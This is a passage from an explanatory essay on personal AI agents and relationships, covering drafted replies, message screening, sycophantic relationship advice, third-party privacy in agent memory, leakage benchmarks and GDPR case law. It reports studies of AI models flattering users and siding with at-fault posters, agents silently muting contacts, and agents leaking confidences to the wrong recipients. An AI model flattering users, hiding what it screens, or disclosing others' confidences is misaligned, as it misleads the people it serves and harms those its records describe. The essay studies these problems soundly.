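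It is also unclear whether the tone spreads to what people write themselves. In the first experiment, people whose partner used smart replies wrote more positively even in their own words. In the second, the differences almost disappeared when the researchers left out the suggested messages.

The participants were paid and talked about policy for about seven minutes, so they had little to lose if the conversation went badly. Hohenstein and colleagues also excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on suggested replies, because those pairs weren't having a meaningful conversation. That was reasonable for a study of smart replies, which made up 14.3% of messages on average. But an agent that drafts nearly every reply would produce the kind of conversation they excluded.

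Friends probably care more than strangers about who wrote a message. ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* describes a 2023 study of 208 adults by Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei. Participants thought a fictional friend who had used AI to help write to them had made less effort than one who wrote without help. Liu adds in Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) that the effect goes beyond the message itself.

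Liu's 2023 study from Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, also covered help from another person. It found no significant difference between human and AI help in how much effort the friend seemed to make, how appropriate the help seemed, or how satisfied and certain people felt about the friendship. This weakens the common defence of agents that busy people have always had secretaries write their letters, because friends may have disliked that too.

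A sample of 208 could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of help. But the review *Human 2.0?*, which covers a wider set of studies, similarly concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that someone has outsourced personal effort. This might matter because, as Wei, Kang and Liu explain in *What if I Use Help for This?*, keeping up a relationship takes sincere effort from both people, and outside help may reduce one person's effort below what a close relationship calls for.

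However, a message written with AI can still take effort. A user who spends half an hour correcting a draft has made more effort than one who quickly types "sorry!!" without help. Participants also judged a fictional friend, whereas real friends know each other's circumstances. If the user is dyslexic or writing in her third language, her friend may see her use of AI as a sign of how much she wanted to get the message right.

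A user who read both studies might conclude that she should use drafts and not tell anyone. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 edition, by default a model should not mislead third parties, either by lying or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding (OpenAI, 2025). The user can override this default with explicit instructions. Few people would call a letter drafted by a secretary a lie, but a friend moved by an apology might feel differently on learning that an agent drafted it.

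The invented user could safely let her agent draft messages to her former partner about the insurance, since neither of them is looking for effort in these messages and a neutral draft may prevent an argument. Letting the agent answer a long letter from her old friend would be less safe. Its reply could mention all the right events, but the friend presumably wrote because she wanted to know what the user had to say.

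### Sending and negotiating

In the smart reply experiments, a person still chose every message. An agent that sends messages on its own also raises the question of what a person can delegate at all.

Some duties only require a result. If an agent renews the user's home insurance, the flat is insured just as well as if the user had done it. Other duties depend partly on who performs them. An apology is meant to show that the person who caused the harm accepts responsibility for it, and an agent can't do that for her. Sitting with a friend in hospital similarly requires the user to be there herself. Most social tasks involve both kinds of duty, so an agent can book dinner with an old friend as long as the user turns up.

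One possible test is whether the recipient would mind finding out that an agent was involved. This works well for apologies, but a touchy friend might also mind learning about a calendar reminder, and that alone hardly makes the reminder wrong. The nature of the task has to count too.

OpenAI's rules for agents, dated September 2025 in its *Model Release Notes*, compare an agent to a consultant who may act only within a scope agreed with the client. Under these rules, an agent should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. By this standard, sending a message is much more serious than drafting one, because the user can't undo a message her friend has read.

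An agent may damage the relationship even if it stays within an agreed scope. For example, the user and her former partner might each have an agent negotiate over the furniture. Her agent learns from old emails that the former partner needs to settle by the end of the month, so it holds out and gets her £150 more. The former partner had been saving her about £40 a month by dealing with the insurer and letting in plumbers, but now stops doing so. If the flat takes six months to sell, she loses about £240, which is more than the £150 she gained.

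The agent in this example did what the user asked. The loss falls outside the negotiation, and only someone with a wider view of the relationship would have taken it into account. The user might have noticed her former partner getting angry and settled for less.

### Screening

Screening can be valuable, especially for someone who is being harassed. An agent could hide a threatening former partner's messages but save them in case the user needs them as evidence. It could also keep a dozen group chats from interrupting an evening's work.

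The objection from autonomy is that hidden screening removes choices the user never knows she had. If the agent holds back an invitation, she can't accept it, decline it or complain about the mistake. Occasional checks may not help much. Suppose the agent holds back 200 messages a month and is wrong about four of them. If she checked 20 of the 200 at random, she would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four.

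The agent has trouble finding its mistakes too. When it ranks a message too low, the user may scroll down and answer it, which corrects the agent. If she never sees the message, she can't correct the agent, so an agent that learns from her behaviour could keep making the same mistake indefinitely while appearing to satisfy her.

Suppose a friend has sent the user nothing for 14 months, so an agent classes the relationship as inactive and mutes her. While she stays silent, the mute holds back no messages and causes no measurable errors. Then she writes that she will be in town on Saturday. The agent holds back her only message in more than a year, the user spends Saturday at home, and the friend concludes that the user isn't interested. An agent that used past messages to estimate the harm of muting her would have put it at zero.

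Secretaries also screen calls, and hardly anyone thinks this threatens their employer's autonomy. But the employer knows about the screening and can ask who rang, and the caller usually hears that someone will pass on the message. Similarly, a user who told her agent to hold her former partner's messages until Monday, apart from anything urgent about the flat, would know what she was missing and could change her mind. The objection is therefore mainly to concealment, and an agent could meet much of it by listing what it has held back.

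In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly wants the assistant to be forthright about any of its actions that a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential", and counts concealing relevant facts as a way of steering people. Muting an old friend without telling the user would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Stanford students told researcher Myra Cheng that many of their peers used AI for relationship advice and to draft break-up texts, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). Some said the AI quickly seemed to take their side. *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the end of a relationship as among the most stressful events people go through, so it is understandable that they want help.

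An agent's advice could do a lot of good. An adviser who isn't involved can notice what an angry person has missed, and an agent is available at two in the morning, when the user's friends are asleep. The danger is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing 11 models for sycophancy and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

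They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much approval changed these ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval.

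| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The most realistic experiment found the smallest effects, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. A fall of half a point is still notable after a single conversation. Making the replies friendlier or labelling them as AI-written did not change the effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship. People trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so telling users that they are talking to AI is unlikely to solve the problem.

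Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Nobody sent the letters, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than answering a survey question about apologising.

The main weakness is that the 10% is the gap between an AI that always approves and one that always disapproves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for the live conversations. They required one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers had no neutral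 condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Less willingness to apologise isn't always bad, either. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had blamed the post's author, but the real conflicts were deliberately chosen to be ambiguous. Some participants may have been blaming themselves for something that wasn't their fault, and an approving reply might have been better advice for them.

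The researchers also looked for a mechanism and found that sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A personal agent could do better than an ordinary chatbot because it may have the other person's messages and could point out one that the user has misread. But it could also do worse if, for example, a contact record describes the user's sister as "resentful". The agent may then read her next message as resentful and confirm the user's grievance with what looks like evidence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and an agent that quotes from the user's files may seem very objective.

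Cheng also worries that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations" (Fortune, 2026). Experiments with one conversation can't test this long-term effect. It is plausible for someone who asks an agent about every awkward text, but someone who uses an agent to rehearse a hard conversation and then has it might become more skilled.

### What developers tell their models

Companies have a commercial reason to allow some flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to use the approving model again. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admits that an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable and says it withdrew the update. It also says it cares less about time spent than about whether users get what they came for, and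 that it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People's preference for the approving model suggests that, for relationship advice, return visits could equally be a sign of flattery.

In the statement, OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" if someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend. Under the approach OpenAI calls "guiding—not deciding", ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons.

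In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. The section has root-level authority, so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI requires the assistant to "support the user's connection to the wider world" and forbids it to form any relationship with a user that undermines that person's capacity or desire for human relationships.

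One of its examples is a user who feels like cutting off all their friends because the friends never understand. The assistant should say that a short break can be fine, warn that talking to nobody may make the user lonelier, and suggest telling the friends how they feel. It would be a bad answer to agree that people let you down and invite the user to rely on the assistant. In another example, a user is no longer sure that she likes her boyfriend. The assistant should ask when her feelings began to change and leave the decision to her, and it would break the rule by telling her to move on.

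This restraint protects the user from an adviser that has heard only one side of the story. But a list of pros and cons can be the wrong response to someone whose partner hits them, when a good friend would speak plainly. The Model Spec allows some plain answers where there is no moral ambiguity, but the assistant has to recognise such a case from what the user chooses to mention. The assistant's questions can also influence the user, because asking when things went wrong brings back different memories from asking what the couple still enjoy together.

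The rule on real-world ties mainly covers what an assistant says in conversation and users' attachment to it, so it fits less well with an agent that affects friendships by sorting and muting. More general rules come closer. Under the Model Spec, the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. OpenAI also says it is committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on site. An agent that prompted the user to write to whichever friend kept her in the app longest would break that commitment, even if each prompt were friendly and true. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, with clearer principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

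In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic says its Claude models should direct people who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm towards human support where possible, including trusted friends and family. That advice would be harder to follow if an agent had muted the user's closest friend for writing too rarely.

Anthropic also reports that, in simulated conversations, its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably, and that the rates Cheng and colleagues measured on older models may not hold for newer ones.

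A second test was much less encouraging. Anthropic asked the models to continue real conversations with earlier versions of Claude, some of which may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, but the company saw significant room for improvement in all three models. It thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, since it had trained Haiku to push back more and testers sometimes found this excessive.

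This second test is closer to the situation of a personal agent, which may have months of conversations in its memory. Suppose the invented user has complained since last winter that her old friend never writes, and the agent has sympathised every time. If she now asks whether to give up on the friendship, the easiest reply is to sympathise again and tell her the choice is hers. But the agent can search her mailbox, and if the last message is a long letter from the friend that she never answered, the most useful thing it can do is show her the letter.

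## What is owed to the people an agent keeps records about?

Suppose the old friend, Maya, said in her unanswered letter that she was leaving her husband, that she was frightened about money, and that she had told nobody else. She chose to confide in the user, not in the agent that found the letter months later and made a note of it, or in the company that runs the agent.

Maya could object to the note even if it is accurate and helps the user be a better friend. Her complaint is about where her words have gone, so showing that the agent makes few mistakes wouldn't answer it.

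### A confidence about a divorce

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, fits this complaint well. On this theory, people respect privacy when they pass information on in ways that follow the norms of the setting it came from, even if the information doesn't stay secret. For example, a doctor may describe a patient's rash to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

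Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, explain that these norms have five parameters. The table applies them to Maya's letter.

| Parameter | When Maya writes | When the agent stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya | The user, by connecting her mailbox |
| Recipient | The user | The agent, the company that runs it, and perhaps people the agent writes to |
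| Subject | Maya and her husband | Maya and her husband |
| Type of information | A confidence about a marriage and money | The same, plus anything the agent infers from it |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which information passes) | In confidence, between friends | The user's settings and the company's terms |

Four of the five parameters have changed, although nobody has gossiped. The transmission principle is the easiest to lose. A note that reads "Maya is getting divorced" records the fact but not Maya's request to tell nobody. A good friend would remember that request, but an agent drafting a dinner invitation can't tell from the note that it needs more discretion than one about a nut allergy.

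Nissenbaum accepts some new flows of information. When a flow breaks an established norm, she asks how it affects people's interests and the purposes of the setting. Friends are supposed to look after each other, so a note that stops the user from addressing a Christmas card to both spouses might well pass this test, but a message telling a mutual friend why Maya won't be at dinner would not.

The storage itself is harder to judge, because friends have no settled norms about agents that read letters. Register and colleagues point out that AI systems may even change what is conventional. If enough people install agents, everyone may come to expect that software will read their letters, and the theory would then give less reason to object. Maya might reasonably reply that she got used to it only because nobody asked whether she agreed.

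### Different relationships with different people

In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), James Rachels argued that control over who knows what about us lets us have different kinds of relationship with different people. Most people are more guarded with a manager than with a sister, and Rachels thought such differences partly make the relationships what they are. He imagined two close friends who can never be alone together. They could confide in each other anyway, which would feel wrong in front of a casual acquaintance, or stick to small talk and eventually stop being close.

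An agent that reads someone's mail might have a similar effect. If Maya had known that software would summarise her letter, she might have left out the part about money. No study here tests whether people write differently to friends who have agents, but there is evidence from people who share an AI account. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies. In one of them, people who expected others to look at the account's history left out sensitive details, deleted conversations or moved to private accounts. Private questions about a disagreement could later be used in a confrontation between the people involved.

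Jeffrey Reiman objected in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* (1976) that intimacy depends on caring about each other, not on exclusive information. People tell a psychoanalyst things they would hesitate to tell a lover, but that doesn't make the analyst a close friend. If Reiman is right, Maya's letter is just as much an act of friendship after software has read it. But his objection doesn't answer Rachels's other point, that people adjust what they say to who is listening.

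It is also debatable whether software counts as a listener. Register and colleagues distinguish "weak access", in which a system merely acquires information, from "strong access", in which someone perceives or understands it. They leave open whether AI agents are capable of strong access. If an agent has only weak access, Maya may have no reason to object until a person reads the note or uses it to make a decision about her.

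But the user is likely to read it. Register and colleagues think privacy protects, among other things, a person's influence over how others interpret them. Maya wrote her letter during a very bad week. If "frightened about money" appears beside her name whenever the user opens her page, that week may affect the friendship long after Maya has found a better job.

### Why Maya's own caution isn't enough

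Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, in *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), survey the ways in which one person's privacy depends on what other people do. Social ties can expose someone, as when the user's mailbox contains Maya's letter. So can similarity, because an observer who knows how people in Maya's position usually behave can guess how she behaves. Being different from others can also reveal information. If five of six colleagues let an insurer see their medical records, the insurer may draw conclusions about the one who refuses.

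Maya can decline to use an agent herself, but this does little to protect what she has already written to others. Suppose she has confided in 50 people by email, and each independently has a 10% chance of connecting their mailbox to an agent. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) mentions the precedent of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It obtained the Facebook data of people who had agreed to take a survey, and of their friends, who knew nothing about it.

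Data from friends can reveal something about people who have never joined a service. In *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks* (2017), David Garcia tested this with data from Friendster, a social network that had closed. At each stage of the network's growth, members' profiles and contact lists helped to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who hadn't yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied each other.

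A simple calculation shows why they might. The number of Maya's friends who reveal their link to her is

friends × share who have joined × share of those who upload their contacts.

If someone has 50 friends, and 20% have joined and 30% of those share their contacts, then 3 friends are sharing contacts. Doubling both percentages raises that to 12, four times as many.

In *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019), James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell used more than 30 million posts by 13,905 Twitter users to estimate how well any method could predict what a person would write next. The posts of a person's contacts alone allowed 95% of the accuracy possible when the person's own posts were included. Posts from eight or nine contacts predicted someone's next words about as well as that person's own past posts did.

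The 95% figure is a share of a maximum accuracy that is itself far below 100%, and no actual program had to reach it. Friends' posts therefore don't predict a person with 95% accuracy, and predicting someone's vocabulary is very different from discovering a divorce. Still, both studies support the weaker conclusion that staying away from a service doesn't keep Maya out of its data, which is bad for her.

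A personal agent often doesn't need such statistics, because it can read directly in the letter what Garcia had to predict. In the smartphone study by Radway and colleagues, only 2.3% of the inferences contained the name of a user, friend or family member, but a contact record always includes a name.

### Friends have always remembered and judged

People don't need a friend's permission to remember things about her. They keep letters, write diaries, ask a sister what she thinks of the friend's marriage, and reach conclusions the friend would hate. The friend has no right to edit their opinion of her. A user with a poor memory may even need notes to be a decent friend. If she may write "Maya, divorce, worried about money, ring in May" in a pocket diary, it isn't obvious why software shouldn't write the same thing for her.

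This is a strong objection, and some common replies to it are weaker than they look. For example, the reply that memories fade while files don't is weak because diaries don't fade either. People can still read what Samuel Pepys wrote about his friends in the 1660s. A permanent record can also be fairer than memory. After a quarrel, the user might remember Maya's letter as self-pitying, and rereading it could correct that impression.

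A permanent record does more harm when a fact in it goes out of date. Maya may have gone back to her husband a month after writing. A person would probably say "last I heard, they were separating", but a note won't include that caution unless somebody builds it in. Register and colleagues add that information is difficult to delete from a trained neural network. That matters if a company trains models on users' records, though an ordinary file is easy to erase.

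Esti Peshin, in The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too* (2026), concedes that people have forwarded and screenshotted messages for years, but thinks that the scale and searchability are new. A screenshot shows one message that someone chose to share, while an agent can search the whole written history of a relationship whenever the user asks.

Her example is an OpenAI plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request requires it and doesn't build a standing index. So an agent can be useful without keeping a page on everyone, but it can still search Maya's old messages.

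Complete records also let an agent discover things that Maya never said. Chen and colleagues describe research in which agents combined traces from messages, emails, calendars and documents to reach sensitive conclusions about people the user knew. Maya might have asked a question about solicitors, sent a change of address and cancelled an anniversary party, which together could suggest that her marriage is ending. A perceptive friend could reach the same conclusion but might tactfully wait for Maya to raise the subject. An agent that updates its records automatically might write the conclusion down before the user has even thought about it.

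A diary's owner decides what to write in it, so the comparison with a diary is weaker when an agent creates records without being asked. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. Those users may have been glad of the entries, but a person's freedom to remember her friends is a poor defence of notes she didn't write and may never have read.

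An agent's records also differ from a diary in a drawer because the company hosting them may be able to read them. Maya's letter was probably on an email company's servers before any agent read it, but the agent adds a short, searchable conclusion about her, such as "in financial difficulty". Most of the concern about company access would disappear if only the user held the encryption key to the records, as Meta has promised for a later version of Muse.

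A thief who breaks into a user's mailbox can already find a private letter, but an agent's notes make the information easier to find. The risk of theft also grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten friends' agents each have a note about Maya's divorce, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in. The chance of at least one theft within ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Maya can't reduce that risk by choosing a better password, because her friends' agents hold the notes.

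The hardest difference to dismiss between agents' records and ordinary gossip is that one company may run many people's agents. Maya might tell one friend about her divorce, another about a job interview abroad and a third about her drinking. A company that hosts all three friends' agents has all three facts, probably filed under the same email address. Gossip can combine them too, but only if Maya's friends talk to each other, and she would have some chance of hearing about it.

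TIME reports that Meta says it does not share one user's Muse data with other Muse agents, and nothing in TIME's findings suggests that Meta merges different users' pages about the same person. But Maya has to take Meta's word for this, even though she may have no dealings with the company.

The comparison with human memory is therefore a good defense of a note that the user asked for and keeps to herself, but a weak defense of a company that holds automatically written pages about millions of people who aren't its customers. The user may owe Maya only what she always owed her, which is to keep her confidence, but with an agent the user can break that confidence without knowing it.

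### How often agents disclose too much

Several recent tests use contextual integrity to measure this. In each, researchers give an assistant information that is appropriate for some recipients but not others, and count how often it shares that information with the wrong ones. *HEAMS* (2026) compares assistants with and without memory on 729 tasks, covering 1,914 details they shouldn't disclose and 2,110 they may.

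| Assistant's memory | Forbidden details disclosed | Permitted details included | Tasks done helpfully with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 26% | 33% |
| Information supplied in the prompt | 51% | 97% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 50% | 85% | 23% |
| Letta | 46% | 78% | 23% |
| HippoRAG | 53% | 96% | 27% |
| MilaMem | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what is necessary | 17% | 57% | 46% |

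Memory makes the assistant more informative but much more likely to leak. The version without memory rarely leaks, presumably because it has little to leak. Limiting recall to what the task needs halves MilaMem's leaks, though the assistant then shares somewhat fewer permitted details. This setup has the best result in the last column, but the assistant still leaked something or failed to help in more than half the tasks.

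Commercial products can make the same mistake. In a small demonstration in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Gemini sent emails for a user and disclosed private details from its memory to the recipients at a rate of 31.9%. These details, which included family members' names and a mother's maiden name, hadn't come up in the conversations about those emails.

How discreet an agent is depends heavily on its model. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked something in 13.7% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, with an average of 67.9% across all 15. These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers used software to search for situations in which other agents leaked. An agent can also be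 competent without being discreet. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task required 96.6% of the time, more often than any other agent reported.

If Maya has an agent too, the two agents may talk to each other. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, tested eight models and found leakage rates of 14% to 29% between different users' agents. The rates were 40% to 67% when one user's own specialised agents, such as a health agent and a social agent, passed information among themselves. Teaching agents to describe a secret more vaguely sometimes backfired by leading them to mention a subject they would otherwise have avoided. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents also disclose more after seeing other agents do so.

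Most of these tests concern the user's own secrets. An agent might guard Maya's less carefully because it doesn't work for her, but the tests don't show whether it does. Hussain and colleagues did test information about several people at once, giving eight openly available models 97 short scenarios involving material such as group photos and shared calendars. Six of the models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person. The models were worse at identifying the other people, and seven of the eight scored below 74%.

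The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that answered yes to every question would have scored 100%. The models were also fairly old and only answered questions, without sending anything. But their weakness in identifying people matters, because an agent can't consider the interests of Maya's husband if it doesn't notice that her letter is also about him.

Training can probably reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of private details at least once over 48 tasks, and a new training method kept this below 5%. If the tasks were independent, 26% would correspond to a leak rate of only about 0.6% per task, so an agent can seem discreet on any given day and still reveal many private details within a few months. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports a rate of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, but GPT-5.5 had also labeled which details were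 private, so the test partly measured whether its behavior matched its own labels.

Another approach is to let the user set rules. *EP-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that gives each contact a trust level, which limits what the agent may disclose to that person. The user can also bar named people from particular memories, so she could keep Maya's divorce from Maya's mother-in-law. Encouragingly, Wang and Jiang found that agents almost always obeyed sharing rules that depended on how close two people were. But someone has to assign the trust levels, and if the agent does it, it must make the same inferences about closeness that the rules were meant to make safer. Maya also sets none of the rules, even though the secret is hers.

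### Seeing and correcting the record

Maya can't object to a note she doesn't know exists. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports that people who don't use Muse have no way to opt out. Researchers have also paid little attention to people in her position. Chen and colleagues counted 123 roles that other people played in the risks they reviewed, and only eight belonged to people involved because the user's data contained information about them. The studies had tested a remedy for 32 (27%) of all 118 risks.

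Developers commonly promise that users can correct an agent's memory. *ComBodied Agents*, the August 2026 paper on human-centred agents, notes that relational data rarely belong to one person and suggests that each participant should be able to see and correct them. This would improve accuracy as well as fairness, because in this story only Maya could tell the agent that she and her husband are back together.

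But the page may also contain things the user said in confidence. She might have told her agent that Maya "takes offence easily" after an argument. Showing Maya that remark would break the terms on which the user shared it, which is the same thing Maya complained about. If the contact were an abusive former partner, even letting them know that the page exists could put the user in danger.

So Maya's claim to see the page can't cover everything on it. Her claim is strongest for statements about her own life, including inferences such as "in financial difficulty", because she can check them and the user often can't. She has the least claim to see the user's opinions. Notes about the friendship are harder to judge, since Maya may sincerely deny a tension that the user feels. Chen and colleagues suggest that, when information involves several people, an assistant could preserve the ambiguity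 instead of merging everything into one account. Here, the agent might record who said what and leave the disagreement unresolved.

Giving Maya access would also create a privacy problem. The company would need to verify her identity and track which statements came from her or concern her. Chen and colleagues warn that labelling information by person in this way can itself increase how much a system stores about people.

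Users can give Maya some of what she is owed without any new system. Hussain and colleagues cite a framework with three steps for anyone who handles other people's data: realise that the data are going somewhere, recognise that others have a stake in them, and respect that stake. Users may fail at the first step, because they see only a button labelled "connect your email", with no mention of Maya. A user who does think of her could withhold her letter from the agent, or reply to it and ask whether she minds the agent keeping a note about her.

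## What does the law allow?

Data protection law rarely requires a user to ask Maya before keeping a note about her, though asking is considerate. The company that runs the user's agent, however, must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union, and the UK kept a close copy of that law after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so the company's obligations there depend mostly on the state.

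### Inferences as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his marked script. The EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The comments were also information about the examiner.

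By the same reasoning, the note "old friend, seems hurt about the wedding" and a closeness score of 0.62 beside the friend's name are personal data about both the friend and the user, even if those inferences are wrong.

An earlier judgment, *YS* (2014), limits what counts as personal data. Immigrants to the Netherlands had asked for the internal memos on their residence applications. The Court held that the facts about them in those memos were personal data but the officials' legal analysis wasn't. An agent's note about Maya is much more like the exam comments, since it assesses a person rather than interpreting a statute.

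### When a partner's name is sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, and the authorities would have published the declaration online with his partner's name. The Court held that publishing the name would count as processing special category data, because a reader could deduce his sexual orientation from it.

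Two later judgments extended this approach. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data about the customer, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

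These rulings are awkward for any company whose agent reads a whole mailbox, because the mailbox will almost certainly contain something about somebody's health. Taken literally, C-184/20 could cover an address book entry like "Maya, married to Tom", since the Court's reasoning isn't limited to same-sex couples. It is hard to believe the Court wanted every address book treated this way, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

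UK courts may take these three judgments into account but don't have to follow them, because they date from after Brexit. The UK regulator's guidance puts more weight on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation meant to draw it. An agent that happened to store Tom's name would probably be at less legal risk in the UK than in Ireland, but one that wrote "probably depressed" would face serious legal risk in both countries.

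### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The Court has interpreted this narrowly in three cases:

| Case | What the person did | Why the exemption didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| *Lindqvist* (2003) | A Swedish church volunteer put up web pages about 18 colleagues, including one's injured foot | Anyone on the internet could read them |
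| *Ryneš* (2014) | A Czech homeowner's security camera also filmed the street and the house opposite | The camera pointed outwards from his private property |
| *Jehovan todistajat* (2018) | Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland kept notes on people they visited, to help them remember at the next visit | Preaching to strangers at their doors went beyond private life |

The notes in the Finnish case look much like contact records. They contained names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances, and the people described hadn't agreed to them. But the Witnesses wrote them for a religious organisation's campaign. A user who keeps notes on her friends for her own use is much closer to someone keeping an address book, which the GDPR's recitals (its explanatory introduction) give as an example of household activity.

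She could lose the exemption by publishing the notes, or by using them to manage her staff or find clients. Even if she keeps it, other laws still apply. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal upheld an order against a woman who had published a book about her former friend, the singer Loreena McKennitt, because parts of it revealed what McKennitt had told her in confidence. If the user's agent forwarded Maya's letter, Maya might have a similar claim against the user in England, even though the user did not intend to reveal anything.

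The user's exemption does not extend to the company. The same recital that covers address books says the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. It is harder to determine which duties the company has, because they depend on whether it is a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and has most of the duties to the people described. A processor acts on a controller's instructions and has far fewer.

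A company could argue that it is only a processor, storing notes on the user's behalf. This argument seems weak for Muse, because Meta decided that there should be a page on every person, chose the six headings and set the pages to update hourly. Encryption might not change this, since the Court held in the Finnish case that the religious community was a joint controller with its members even if it never saw their notes.

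### Lawful basis and notice

A controller needs a lawful basis for using anyone's data. Meta has a contract with the user but none with Maya, and she hasn't consented. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires that someone has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that Maya's interests don't outweigh it. The user's interest counts as well as the company's.

A friend's nut allergy would pass these three steps easily, but they aren't enough, because the allergy is health data and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. Unless Maya has made the allergy public, the company would probably need her explicit consent to record it. The most useful and harmless entry in a contact record may therefore be one of the hardest to justify. Maya would mind an entry saying "in financial difficulty" far more, but that isn't special category data. The company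 would have to weigh its reasons for keeping that entry against her interests, and she could reasonably object that she told a friend and didn't expect anyone to build a file.

*AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in advertising by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things that people never provided and wouldn't reasonably expect. Its central finding is that AI agents create no new set of data protection requirements for advertisers, though they can change how companies need to apply the existing ones. The report is about choosing adverts, but the same law applies to personal agents that infer the value of relationships.

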